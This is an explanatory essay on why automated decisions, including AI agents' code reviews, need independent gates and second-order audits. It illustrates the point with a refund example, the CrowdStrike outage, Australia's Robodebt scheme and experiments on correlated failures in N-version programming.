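# Layered, independent checking of automated decisions

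## What is wrong with letting one checker vouch for itself?

Layered checking means putting an automated decision through more than one test before it takes effect. Banks and nuclear plants have long worked this way, and merchants did something similar centuries before computers. More recently, the tests have often been automated too, with one program or AI model approving what another decides. This is cheap and fast, but there may be nothing else to stop a bad decision from taking effect, and no way for anyone to notice that the approving program has stopped working.

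Suppose an online shop pays refunds automatically, and a customer reports that a kettle arrived broken. A language model reads the message, looks up the order and proposes a £40 refund. The model is the *producer*, meaning whoever or whatever makes the decision. Before the shop pays, a rules program uses the order record to check whether the order exists, whether the customer has already had a refund for it, and whether the amount is no more than the price. The rules program is a *checker*, a job that a person or another language model could also do. If the checker can stop the payment by refusing it, it is also a *gate*. A checker that only adds a warning to the file is not a gate, however accurate it is, because the shop still pays the refund.

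A checker can make two kinds of error. A *false accept* (also called a miss or false negative) is a bad refund that it lets through. A *false reject* (also called a false alarm or false positive) is a good refund that it stops. False rejects are easier to discover, because a customer with an honest claim will often complain when the shop turns it down. Somebody who got £40 for a working kettle has no reason to write in, so the shop has to look for its false accepts.

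Looking for a checker's mistakes is a *second-order check*, a check on whether the checker works. An accountant might pull old refunds from the files each month and use delivery records and photographs to work out which ones the rules program should have refused. A fraud model that scores each refund after the rules program has passed it is instead a second check of the same decision. It is meant to stop bad payments, not to find out how often the rules program fails.

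### What the log leaves out

Suppose the producer proposes 1,000 refunds in a month and 50 of them are bad. The rules program refuses 30 of the bad ones and approves the rest, so the shop pays 20 refunds it should have refused. Now suppose that in another month only 30 of the 1,000 are bad, and the program refuses exactly those 30. The log for each month contains 30 refusals and 970 approvals, so a manager could not tell from these counts in which month the shop paid bad refunds.

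A little algebra makes the problem plain. Write *N* for the number of proposals, *B* for the number of bad ones, *c* for the share of bad ones that the checker catches and *f* for the share of good ones that it wrongly stops. The number of refusals is then

*R* = *cB* + *f*(*N* − *B*).

The manager can read *N* and *R* off the log and wants to know *c*, but *B* and *f* are also unknown, which leaves one equation with three unknowns. Even if the manager knew that *f* was zero, 30 refusals could come from a checker that catches all of 30 bad refunds, 60% of 50, or 10% of 300. If *f* may be above zero, they could also come from a checker that catches nothing and turns away 30 honest customers. Keeping the log for longer does not help, because it only makes the estimate of the refusal rate *R*/*N* more precise.

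A more detailed log doesn't help much either. The checker could record a reason and a confidence score for each verdict, and low scores might be a sensible place to start looking. But the 20 bad refunds went through because the checker judged them acceptable, and its scores come from the same judgement. To learn whether a score of 95% is reliable, somebody has to compare it with evidence about the refund from a source other than the checker.

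### A second gate and an audit do different jobs

The shop has only one checker, so every false accept becomes a payment. It also has no outside evidence, so nobody knows how many false accepts there are. These two faults need different repairs, but they tend to occur together because a shop with one checker usually judges it by that checker's own dashboard.

Suppose the shop adds the fraud model as a second gate, and it catches 12 of the 20 bad refunds that get past the rules program, so only 8 go out. If a botched update makes the rules program approve everything, the fraud model can still refuse bad refunds, so the shop no longer relies on a single gate. But the shop learns only slightly more about how well its programs work. If the 12 extra refusals were correct, the rules program missed at least 12 bad refunds. Neither log records the other 8 as errors, so the shop cannot tell from the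 logs whether the fraud model catches most of the bad refunds that reach it or very few. If both programs use the same faulty delivery data, their errors are correlated, and the fraud model might refuse none of the 20. A manager could easily take that as proof that the rules program was working perfectly.

Suppose the shop hires the accountant instead. The accountant re-examines all 1,000 proposals against outside records and finds the 20 misses. The shop then knows that its rules program catches 30 out of 50 bad refunds, and can decide whether to accept that or repair the program. But it has already paid the 20 bad refunds. The rules program is still the only check before payment, so until somebody changes something, about 20 more will go out in any month with the same mix of claims.

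| Arrangement | Bad refunds paid, out of 50 | What the shop knows about its checks |
|---|---|---|
| Rules program alone | 20 | It refused 30 refunds |
| Rules program, then fraud model | 8 | They refused 42 between them; the rules program missed at least 12 |
| Rules program, with an audit | 20 | The rules program catches 30 of 50 |
| Both programs, with an audit of both | 8 | The rules program catches 30 of 50, and the fraud model 12 of the remaining 20 |

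Public auditors have for some time separated controls from the monitoring of controls. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, sets the internal control rules for federal agencies. The current edition applies from fiscal year 2026, according to *The Green Book*, GAO's guide to the rules. Under the rules, in GAO's *Federal Internal Control Standards*, preventive controls act before a bad payment is made, and detective controls find it afterwards so that somebody can correct it. Monitoring is the separate duty of checking whether those controls work. GAO considers automated controls generally more reliable than manual ones because they are less open to human error, but it does not exempt them from monitoring. It also considers an evaluation more objective when the reviewers are not responsible for the activity they review.

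GAO acknowledges that some activities can serve as either a control or monitoring, depending on when and how an agency carries them out. For example, the shop's review of paid refunds is a late check on those decisions if the shop is trying to recover money from particular customers, but a second-order check if it is trying to estimate how many bad refunds get past the rules program. Federal agencies do something very similar to the second kind of review when they estimate their improper payments, which GAO wants managers to do partly to evaluate the controls.

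Some engineering advice for AI systems covers only half of this. SE-ML's *Use an Independent Verification Layer for ML Outputs*, one entry in a catalogue of 57 practices for machine learning, advises engineers never to let a model be the sole judge of its own output. It recommends building a separate verifier that shares no code, weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or runtime dependencies with the model, and logging every verdict. This seems right as advice about gates. But the entry also recommends tracking the rate of failed verifications as a measure of how the model is doing, and by the equation above, that rate also depends on the checker's catch rate. If refusals drop from 30 a month to 20, the producer may have improved, with bad refunds down from 50 to about 33, or the checker may have got worse, with its catch rate down from 60% to 40%. The entry includes no step for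 testing the verifier, so an engineer who followed it exactly could mistake a worsening checker for an improving model.

### Where the idea comes from

The oldest relevant practice is probably *separation of duties*, the rule that no one person may both carry out and approve the same act. According to the City of Springfield's *Interesting facts about Internal Auditing*, kings and merchants employed auditors before the 15th century, and separation of duties and independent verification probably began around then. The dating is loose, and the source is a city audit office's short summary rather than a historian's account. Modern banks use a version of the rule called "maker-checker" or "four eyes", in which one employee enters a payment and another has to confirm it. GAO asks agencies to consider separating authority over a transaction, custody of the assets and the accounting for them. In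 the shop, that would mean that whoever approves refunds neither holds the money nor keeps the books. GAO also acknowledges that two employees who collude can defeat the separation.

Maker-checker alone adds a second check of the decision, but it doesn't establish whether the second employee reads the payments before confirming them. This is an old worry, usually expressed in a line from the Roman poet Juvenal, who wrote in the 1st and 2nd centuries: *quis custodiet ipsos custodes?*, or who will guard the guards themselves? The line comes from a satire on marriage, in which friends advise a husband to lock his wife in and he replies that she will start with the guards. Modern editors regard the familiar lines as a later insertion into the poem. In a longer version, which an Oxford student found in a manuscript in 1899, the guards keep quiet about the wife's affairs in exchange for sex with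 her. Like the manager with the two logs, the husband can't tell a guard who has seen nothing from one who has been bribed, because both report nothing. Hiring another guard wouldn't help if she can bribe him too.

Nuclear engineers developed a scheme that includes both repairs, called *defence in depth*. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by an expert group that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, traces how it grew. Designers began by placing physical barriers between radioactive material and the environment, then found that the barriers also needed protecting. An early version of the scheme had three levels: cautious design, control of abnormal operation, and safety systems to contain an accident. After the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, and further research on severe accidents, it grew to five levels with the addition of severe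 accident management and off-site emergency response. Engineers in chemical plants and refineries use a similar idea called "layers of protection".

The IAEA group treats the independence of the levels as key because it keeps a failure at one level from spreading to the next. It also wants safety systems to be testable, to give clear evidence that they are available and perform as they should. The group says that having several levels does not justify running a plant with one of them missing. The doctrine is still current, since the IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024) extends it to small modular reactors.

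An observation in the 1996 report connects the two repairs. If a plant has several independent levels, each component needs only moderate reliability, so engineers can observe its failures and count them. With fewer levels, each has to be so reliable that past experience yields hardly any data on it. The same reasoning applies to refunds. Suppose the shop can tolerate paying one of every 1,000 bad refunds that the producer proposes. A single gate would have to miss no more than 1 in 1,000, and with 50 bad proposals a month the shop would wait 20 months, on average, to see one miss. Two gates whose errors were unrelated could reach the same target while each missed about 1 in 32. If both gates judged every proposal, a full audit of one month would be likely to find a miss or two by each. The shop would still need the audit to collect this evidence, but adding a second gate can greatly reduce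 the time it takes.

### Why it matters more in 2026

In software development, the practice of machines checking machines has spread fast enough for surveys to measure it. Between May and July, JetBrains (2026), a company that sells tools for programmers, asked over 15,000 professional developers how they had produced the previous month's code for work. On average, they estimated that about 47% of it was written entirely by AI agents. This figure is rough, because the averages for agent-written, AI-assisted and hand-written code add up to about 112%. Before new code joins a product, its author normally submits a set of changes, known as a pull request, and a reviewer approves it or sends it back. The author is the producer and the reviewer is a checker, usually with the power of a gate.

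Reviewers are struggling to keep up. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that*, reported in November on a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Half of them said that pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI coding tools, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. The result that gave the article its headline was that 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. (It is a coincidence that JetBrains also arrived at 47%; that figure is a share of code, and this one is a share of respondents.)

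CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. It benefits from the message that review is overloaded and that agents should not check their own work, and its chief executive told Kerner that "review is the only gate left". The sponsorship is a reason to read the headline figure carefully more than a reason to discard it. The 47% did not say that the agent's review was the only review, and in the same survey 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. If the same people answered both questions, at least 29% of respondents have both agents reviewing agents' code and people reading most of it. Organisations that rely on agents' review alone are probably a good deal rarer than the headline suggests, although the human review may not be strong. In the survey, 58% said they understand the intent of AI-generated changes but not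 every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests.

In the survey, 74% of respondents said that a person always or usually verifies what AI review tools flag. That is worth doing, but it mainly catches false rejects. In the shop, it would mean checking the 30 refusals but not the 970 approvals. In code review, false accepts are the defects that reach users. More worryingly, only 22% of respondents said their organisations track those defects, while 30% track how many tokens, the units of text that AI vendors bill for, their tools use.

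## What has happened when a single check was trusted?

The refund shop had only one check, and nobody had outside evidence of how well it worked. Both faults have done serious damage in real organisations. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world with an update that only one program had vetted. In Australia, between 2015 and 2019, a government scheme called Robodebt used an automated calculation to demand money from welfare recipients, often wrongly. In 2017 an official reviewer investigated the scheme and published a report, which its defenders then used to keep it going.

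### CrowdStrike's validator

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, software that monitors customers' computers for signs of attack. Its sensor, the part that runs on each machine, includes a kernel driver, which is code that runs in the core of the operating system. This position lets the driver track most of what the machine does, but a fault in the driver can crash the whole computer.

The company updates its sensors in two ways. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), new sensor code goes through automated and manual tests and then a staged release, first to the company's own computers, then to early adopters and finally to everyone. Customers can also choose to stay a version or two behind. The company also sends out small files of behaviour patterns for the sensor to look for. CrowdStrike treats these files as configuration data rather than code, and releases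 them quickly because attackers change their methods quickly. The July update was one of these pattern files.

On this second route, new pattern files had to pass a check by a program called the Content Validator. Engineers wrote patterns by filling in template fields, and a definitions file recorded how many fields each template had and what belonged in them. The validator checked that a new pattern file agreed with the definitions file. On the customer's machine, a component called the Content Interpreter then compared the pattern in each field with a value from the sensor.

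In February 2024 CrowdStrike introduced a template for attacks that abuse named pipes, a channel through which Windows programs pass data to one another. The definitions file listed 21 fields for it, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). The validator compared the pattern files only with the definitions file, and correctly found that both had 21 fields. Engineers also wrote the patterns on a screen built from the definitions file, so writing and checking both relied on a document that didn't match the running software. A single fault that makes several safeguards fail together is called a *common cause*.

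### Why the tests and four releases missed it

The mismatch could do harm only if the interpreter tried to read the 21st value. For nearly five months it didn't, because every pattern file for this template had a wildcard, which matches any value, in the last field. CrowdStrike's automated tests used 12 fixed cases with hand-picked data, and these had a wildcard there too. On 5 March the template passed a stress test that used a pattern designed to match any possible value. That is a sensible way to put a system under load, but it could not reveal this fault.

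CrowdStrike released the first patterns for the template later that day and three more sets in April, and all four worked. This looks like a track record, but it was worth nothing as evidence about the 21st field. By Bayes' rule,

odds of a mismatch after four successes = odds before × P(four successes | mismatch) / P(four successes | no mismatch).

With a wildcard in the last field, a release would have been equally likely to work whether or not the numbers matched. The fraction is therefore 1, and the odds stay the same whether there were four such releases or forty.

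At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more sets of patterns, one of which had a real pattern in the 21st field. The interpreter tried to read the 21st entry from a list of 20, got whatever lay in memory just past the end of the list, and tried to use it as an address. The address was invalid, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later, at 05:27, and computers that had been offline throughout were unaffected. Ten days later, about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online.

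The company gives three reasons for releasing the file: the tests in March, the earlier successful releases, and "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator". The first two involved other pattern files, and only the validator had checked this one.

CrowdStrike had other safeguards, but they either didn't cover new pattern files or didn't work. The company released sensor code in stages, but apparently not pattern files, since it afterwards listed staged release of those files as something to introduce. Microsoft's certification programme tests each new version of the sensor with the pattern files that exist at the time, so it could not cover a file written months later. CrowdStrike had also designed the interpreter to cope with faulty content, but the interpreter didn't check whether it was reading past the end of its list.

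A security company that holds back a new pattern for a week leaves its customers open to attack for that week, but a useful second check need not have taken long. The crash came the next time Windows notified the sensor about a named pipe, so a short trial on the company's own computers would very probably have exposed the fault.

### What the remedies add

CrowdStrike announced many repairs. Some add a second check of each pattern file, some are second-order checks, and some only fix what was already there.

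| Remedy | What it adds |
|---|---|
| The validator rejects patterns for more fields than the sensor supplies | Neither; it repairs the first check |
| The interpreter refuses to read past the end of its list | A second check, on the customer's machine |
| The build tools compare each template's definition with the sensor's code | A second-order check, on the document that the validator relies on |
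| Tests of each template put a real pattern in every field | Neither; it widens an existing check of the template |
| Every new set of patterns goes through its own tests before release | A second check |
| Release in stages, with a pause to watch for crashes | A second check, on live machines |
| Customers choose when and where to accept pattern files | A possible second check, if they try files out first |
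| Two outside firms review the sensor's code | A second check of the code, though not of each pattern file |
| An independent review of the whole quality process | A second-order check |

The bounds check that CrowdStrike added to the interpreter on 25 July would have prevented the crash by itself, whatever the validator had approved. A staged release would still have crashed some computers, but if CrowdStrike had stopped after a first stage covering, say, 1% of machines, the other 99% would have been safe.

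These extra gates also produce a little second-order evidence about the validator. Whenever a test or an early stage of release catches a bad file the validator approved, CrowdStrike learns of a false accept, but the count is only a minimum, as with the refund shop's fraud model. The process review could reveal more, but CrowdStrike commissioned it after a disaster and did not describe it as recurring. Neither of the company's two documents describes a regular test in which someone gives the validator known bad files and counts how many it approves. CrowdStrike now depends much less on the validator, but it may not know much more about how often the validator is wrong.

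### How Robodebt produced debts

Australia relied for years on a faulty calculation to check welfare recipients' incomes. The law bases each payment on what the recipient actually earned in that fortnight, but the figures that employers report to the tax office can cover a whole year. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid the benefits, had long compared those figures with what recipients reported to look for people who had under-reported their earnings. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a law blog post that reproduces much of a public inquiry's overview, describes what changed in 2015. Under the new scheme, DHS divided the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights it covered and treated the result as the person's income in each of them.

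Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights, in which she truthfully reports earning nothing. Her income for the year is $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $100. The calculation treats her as having hidden $1,000 in each fortnight on benefit, so it produces an overpayment of $450 each time and a total debt of $5,850, although she owes nothing. Errors like this don't cancel out over many people, because people tend to claim when they earn least, and the yearly average overstates their income in those fortnights.

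DHS had good evidence of the problem before the scheme began. In 2014 its own analysis found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts that staff worked out by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's summary of the inquiry's report, which the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet later released. Some of those differences may have been small. This was a second-order check of the kind the refund shop lacked, but the proposal went ahead despite the very poor result.

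### The missing officer and the burden of proof

Before Robodebt, a mismatch between the two sets of figures only started an investigation. Compliance officers took up about 20,000 of the most suspicious files each year. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required employers to say what they had paid and when. The officer could therefore stop a case, and also gathered evidence from outside the two databases. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* puts the number of cases planned for the new scheme at 866,857. Most of the work was to happen online with as little human involvement as possible, and the predicted savings depended on this.

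That left the recipient as the only check. DHS sent people a letter asking them to go online and explain the discrepancy. If they did not disprove the figure, it raised a debt, sometimes with a 10% penalty. It asked for details going back as long as five years, although its website had told people to keep payslips for six months. It deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters. Some people confirmed the employer's figure because it was correct for the year, with no warning that DHS would then spread it evenly across their fortnights.

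Many others never answered. In pilots with 2,600 people in 2015, about 60% did not respond, so DHS could have predicted that it would use averaging in most cases. By late January 2017 it had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system. Officials continued to call averaging a "last resort".

Critics at the time repeated the refund manager's mistake. DHS reported that about 80% of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt, and critics called the other 20% the error rate, although those cases had ended without a debt. The wrong debts were among the 80%, and nobody could count them without going back to the payslips. According to a whistle-blower whose account appears in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, DHS did not allow staff to check the automated results against evidence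 that recipients or employers had already provided.

In early 2017 the minister brought back a manual step before DHS calculated an averaged debt. This restored a human check, but it differed from the old one because the scheme still used averaging.

### What became of the legal doubts

Government lawyers had spotted the central problem before the scheme started. Late in 2014 the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy, asked its in-house lawyers about averaging, and they advised that it might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 DHS briefed ministers that DSS believed the plan would need new legislation. By early March the proposal for Cabinet said that no legislation was necessary, although the plan had not changed. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet summary, officials had removed the references to averaging and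 added an assurance that the way DHS assessed income would stay the same.

Legal advice is also a check, but in this case the people it was meant to restrain controlled who saw it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) investigated six people over the affair and found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One was a DHS manager who had intentionally misled DSS officers while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared. The investigation cleared the other four, though the earlier inquiry had judged some of them severely.

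By January 2017 newspapers were reporting many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts, and DSS asked its lawyers again, this time whether averaging was lawful as a last resort. The lawyer who answered later testified that a colleague had told her, in substance, that the department needed a legal justification. She said yes, but only "on a general basis", without details of where the income information came from, and she cited no statute or case.

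### What the Ombudsman had to go on

The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigates complaints about Australian government agencies and is independent of them, so its Robodebt inquiry was a second-order check. It opened the inquiry on 10 January 2017 after a high volume of complaints, and asked DHS for documents including legal advice, according to its *Ombudsman gives evidence at Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023).

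Emails collected by the National Anti-Corruption Commission show how DSS handled a request from the Ombudsman's staff on 19 February for any legal advice on averaging, past or present. Two DSS lawyers said the request covered the 2014 advice, but DSS sent only the favourable advice from 2017.

The Ombudsman's staff found out about the gap because the two departments had not coordinated their answers. DHS had already given them the February 2015 briefing, which mentioned that DSS thought new legislation was necessary. The staff wrote to DSS again and quoted the briefing. On 1 March DSS sent both pieces of advice and said that the first was about an earlier version of the plan and that DHS had since adjusted the process. This was false, since the plan had always given recipients a chance to correct the figures. The anti-corruption investigators found that a deputy secretary at DSS had intentionally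 misled the Ombudsman, but they considered the admissible evidence too weak for a prosecution.

Meanwhile, DHS tried to shape the text of the Ombudsman's report. When the Ombudsman's office shared an outline, a DHS manager told colleagues they had an opportunity to "effectively co-write the report", because the office was short of time and could paste in wording that DHS suggested. Another wrote that the aim for a coming meeting was to remove problem areas, particularly the sections on accuracy and fairness. InDaily's *Robodebt officials ‘co-wrote’ Ombudsman’s report* (2022) reports that a third former official readily admitted trying to influence the Ombudsman. DHS went well beyond correcting factual errors, which auditors normally allow the audited body to do.

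The Ombudsman had some evidence of its own, from public complaints and its staff's fieldwork inside DHS, and it identified flaws in how the scheme ran. But the main evidence it is known to have used on whether averaging was lawful came from the departments under review: the two pieces of advice, DSS's explanation of them, and a letter from the head of DSS saying his department was satisfied the scheme met legislative requirements. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet summary records that he had not known of the 2014 advice and took no steps to check, and that the Ombudsman gave his assurance substantial weight and printed it as an appendix to the report.

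Both departments then cited the Ombudsman's report, including that letter, to defend the scheme. The Ombudsman had relied largely on the head of DSS, who had relied on his staff, but a minister reading the file could have counted the lawyer, the head of DSS and the Ombudsman as three separate sources of reassurance.

Deception explains only part of the failure. The acting Ombudsman told the inquiry that he had doubted the advice at the time and should have referred the matter to a tribunal, according to InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023). A draft of his report raised questions about legality, but the final version left them out. His former senior assistant testified that if the office had seen certain withheld advice, it would have publicly called for the government to scrap the scheme, as The Canberra Times reported. That is easier to say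 in hindsight, and the office already had the 2014 advice when it published its report, although the false explanation that came with that advice gave the office a reason to discount it.

On 8 March 2017, a month before the Ombudsman reported, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal who had other evidence correctly concluded in one recipient's case that averaging was unlawful because it was not enough evidence to calculate a debt. DHS did not appeal the decision or change the scheme to comply with it.

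The Ombudsman's conclusion can still be misread. The National Anti-Corruption Commission writes that he determined the scheme to be consistent with legislative requirements, which is close to the wording of the DSS letter. But the public inquiry, after examining his investigation in detail, found that he had abstained from commenting on the point. It judged that the investigation "did more harm than good" because the scheme's defenders could use it to deflect criticism, as quoted in The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*. In its response to the inquiry, the Australian Government counted 681,292 reviews under the version of the scheme that began in early 2017. Averaging ended only after the Solicitor-General advised against it in September 2019, and the government later repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people.

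The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended a legal duty on departments to help the Ombudsman, another power for the Ombudsman to obtain information, and a log of the office's communications with any agency under investigation. These changes would make it harder to hide a document, but the Ombudsman would still be asking the department for its own account. The *Report* also recommended a body to monitor and audit automated decisions, including their technical workings. That body could recalculate a sample of debts from payslips, which would give it evidence that no department had prepared.

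### Nothing behind the gate, and a reviewer without evidence

Robodebt had safeguards that would have helped CrowdStrike a lot. DHS ran pilots and a limited release before sending out 20,000 letters a week, its staff raised objections, and an outside office investigated. None of this stopped the scheme, partly because a wrong debt does not look wrong on a screen. CrowdStrike's only checker had approved its faulty file, but the company could withdraw it after 78 minutes because crashing computers made the fault obvious.

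At CrowdStrike, the checker was wrong and no other check followed it. In Australia, a reviewer did follow, but it relied on the departments it was reviewing to answer the most important question. A reviewer that relied on CrowdStrike in the same way would not have caught the error either. If the company had given it the definitions file and asked whether the validator was applying that file properly, the correct answer would have been yes.

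## What makes two checks independent?

The Commonwealth Ombudsman was formally independent of the departments it reviewed, but it relied on them for advice on whether averaging was lawful, so it was likely to be wrong whenever they were. For catching bad decisions, what matters is whether two checkers tend to make the same errors, which can't be determined from an organisation chart.

Two checkers are *independent* if, among bad decisions, one missing a case makes it no likelier that the other misses it. In the refund shop, the rules program missed 20 of 50 bad refunds, and the fraud model then missed 8 of those 20, or 40%. Whether the two are independent depends on how the fraud model would do on the other 30, which it never normally sees because the rules program has already refused them. If it would miss 12 of the 30, its miss rate is 40% there too, and the programs are independent. If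 it would miss only 2, it misses 10 of all 50, or 20%, and independence would predict 50 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 4 joint misses. There are actually 8. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, calls the ratio of actual to predicted joint failures the dependency factor:

*D* = P(both miss) / (P(A misses) × P(B misses)).

In this example *D* is 2. A *D* of 1 means independence, and a *D* below 1 means that each checker tends to catch what the other misses. Two checkers that each miss 1 bad refund in 32 together miss about 1 in 1,000 if *D* is 1, but about 1 in 100 if *D* is 10.

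Two checkers' agreement rate is a poor substitute for *D*. If 950 of 1,000 refunds are good and both checkers approve all 950, they agree at least 95% of the time, even if they never miss the same bad refund.

Buying checkers from two vendors or giving them separate permissions may be worthwhile for other reasons, but it doesn't guarantee a low *D*. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) present a system in which an AI agent cannot write to the program that checks its work. They call this independence structural and acknowledge that their work doesn't show that the agent's errors and the checker's errors are uncorrelated.

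### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Engineers once hoped that separate development would be enough to make programs independent. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to one another. The programs run side by side, and a vote decides the output. By the mid-1980s, two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps on the Airbus A310.

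Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, the same specification and told them not to discuss it. Each student wrote a small anti-missile program that reads radar reflections and decides whether they come from a threat. A program had to pass 200 random test cases to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases, and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs for a case differed from those of a heavily tested reference program.

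Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on more than 99% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed together, including two tests on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply there would have been only about 126 such tests. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently, though only for this one task.

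Programs written by students taught at different universities also failed together. One Virginia program failed 2,297 times and one Irvine program 936 times. If their failures had been independent, they would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times.

Some of the shared mistakes were simple. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer handled only one of these cases. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases. Different mistakes could also make programs fail together. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* describes joint failures from faults that looked unrelated and were sometimes in entirely different parts of the programs.

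### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown how this can happen without any contact between programmers. Imagine everyone who might have written the program, and write θ(*x*) for the share of them whose program would fail on input *x*. If an engineer picks two of these people at random, the chance that both programs fail on *x* is θ(*x*)². Over all inputs, the chance of a joint failure is the average of this:

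E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

If the two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail on a random input would be (E[θ])², where θ is the difficulty of the input. The actual probability is higher by the variance of θ, so programs chosen this way fail independently only if every input is equally hard.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time rather than the 25% expected if they were independent.

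The gap is small because the difficulty hardly varies. With refunds it could vary a lot. Suppose 90% of bad refunds are clumsy attempts that a typical checker misses 2% of the time, and the other 10% come with a well-forged photograph that a typical checker misses 60% of the time. The average miss rate is then 7.8%. If two checkers' misses were independent, both would miss 0.6% of bad refunds, but they will actually both miss 3.6%, so *D* is about 6. If every bad refund were equally hard, *D* would be 1 however poor the checkers were.

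Eckhardt and Lee consider one hypothetical population of programs that fail once in 5,000 runs. They calculate that a majority vote would need 17 of these programs to bring failures below one in a billion. If the programs failed independently, five would be enough. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify the assumption of independence at such low failure rates.

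The structure of a task can also make errors appear together. Suppose a program approves a refund if at least one of several conditions holds. A mistake that makes one condition come out true when it should be false changes the result only when all the others are false. Two programs with unrelated mistakes of this kind will therefore tend to go wrong on the same refunds. Bishop thinks that Knight and Leveson's anti-missile program, which has many such steps, may be close to a worst case, which is a good reason not to expect the same figures from other programs.

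Some inputs are also hard for all AI systems. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (Zhang, 2026) describes a study by Li and colleagues in which the errors of 14 competent systems were concentrated in the same 141 situations. Most of the wrong actions came after a system had read the facts correctly. Using ordinary code to work out the action from a model's own answers about the facts closed the gap between reading the facts and acting on them.

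So what is hard for one kind of checker can be easy for another. Littlewood and Miller built this into the theory in 1989, as Bishop explains. If checkers of kinds A and B have different patterns of difficulty, the chance of a joint miss is

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

If the cases that are hard for A are mostly easy for B, the covariance is negative and the pair fails together less often than two independent checks would. Bishop reports real examples of this among faults in reactor-protection programs. One fault could only produce a wrong 1 and its counterpart in another program could only produce a wrong 0, so the two faults never caused a failure on the same input.

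### Why imperfect diversity can still help

Supporters of N-version programming, led by Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, objected that Knight and Leveson had relied on students, followed a casual development process and tested too little. Knight and Leveson replied that a NASA-led study of 20 programs, in which one of their critics took part, had also rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently.

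Voting can still be useful when programs don't fail independently, as Knight and Leveson's programs show. On average, a single program failed about 700 times in the million tests and a majority of three failed about 40 times, so voting cut failures by a factor of about 17. If the programs had failed independently, a majority of three would have failed about once. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the number of failures by a factor of about 40.

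Hatton (1997) concluded in *N-version design versus one good version* that running several separate versions in parallel beats even the best single version, especially where failure has serious consequences. The size of the benefit varies a lot between experiments. According to Bishop, using three of the NASA programs together instead of one reduced failures by a factor of only about four on average. In a later flight-control experiment, with better testing and fewer shared faults, the factor was about 13.

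Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI in place of students. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. On 429 of a million tests, at least two of these programs failed, whereas about 115 such tests would be expected if the programs failed independently. Most of the faulty programs made the same geometry mistake. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. These programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can contain the points if they form a long, flat triangle. The mistake occurred in Pascal, Python and Rust, and in code from several companies' tools.

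Ron and colleagues also found that a vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which they regard as strong evidence for the method. This seems too generous, because most of the improvement came from outvoting one bad program. That program failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures, while the other 47 averaged about 173. Voting could not remove a mistake that two members of a trio shared, and the worst trios still failed 419 times.

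### What checkers can share

Two checkers with nothing in common can still both miss a bad refund because the case is hard. In practice, most pairs share something, which gives them more ways to miss the same bad refund.

| What they share | How both could miss the same bad refund |
|---|---|
| Code or model | Both use one routine to match customers with accounts, and it fails to link two accounts that belong to the same person |
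| Training data | Both models learned from old claims in which nobody had spotted a forged photograph |
| Context | Both start from a summary of the claim that leaves out the customer's earlier refund |
| Evidence source | Both consult delivery records that the courier has stopped updating |
| Specification | Both apply a written policy that forgets to exclude sale items |
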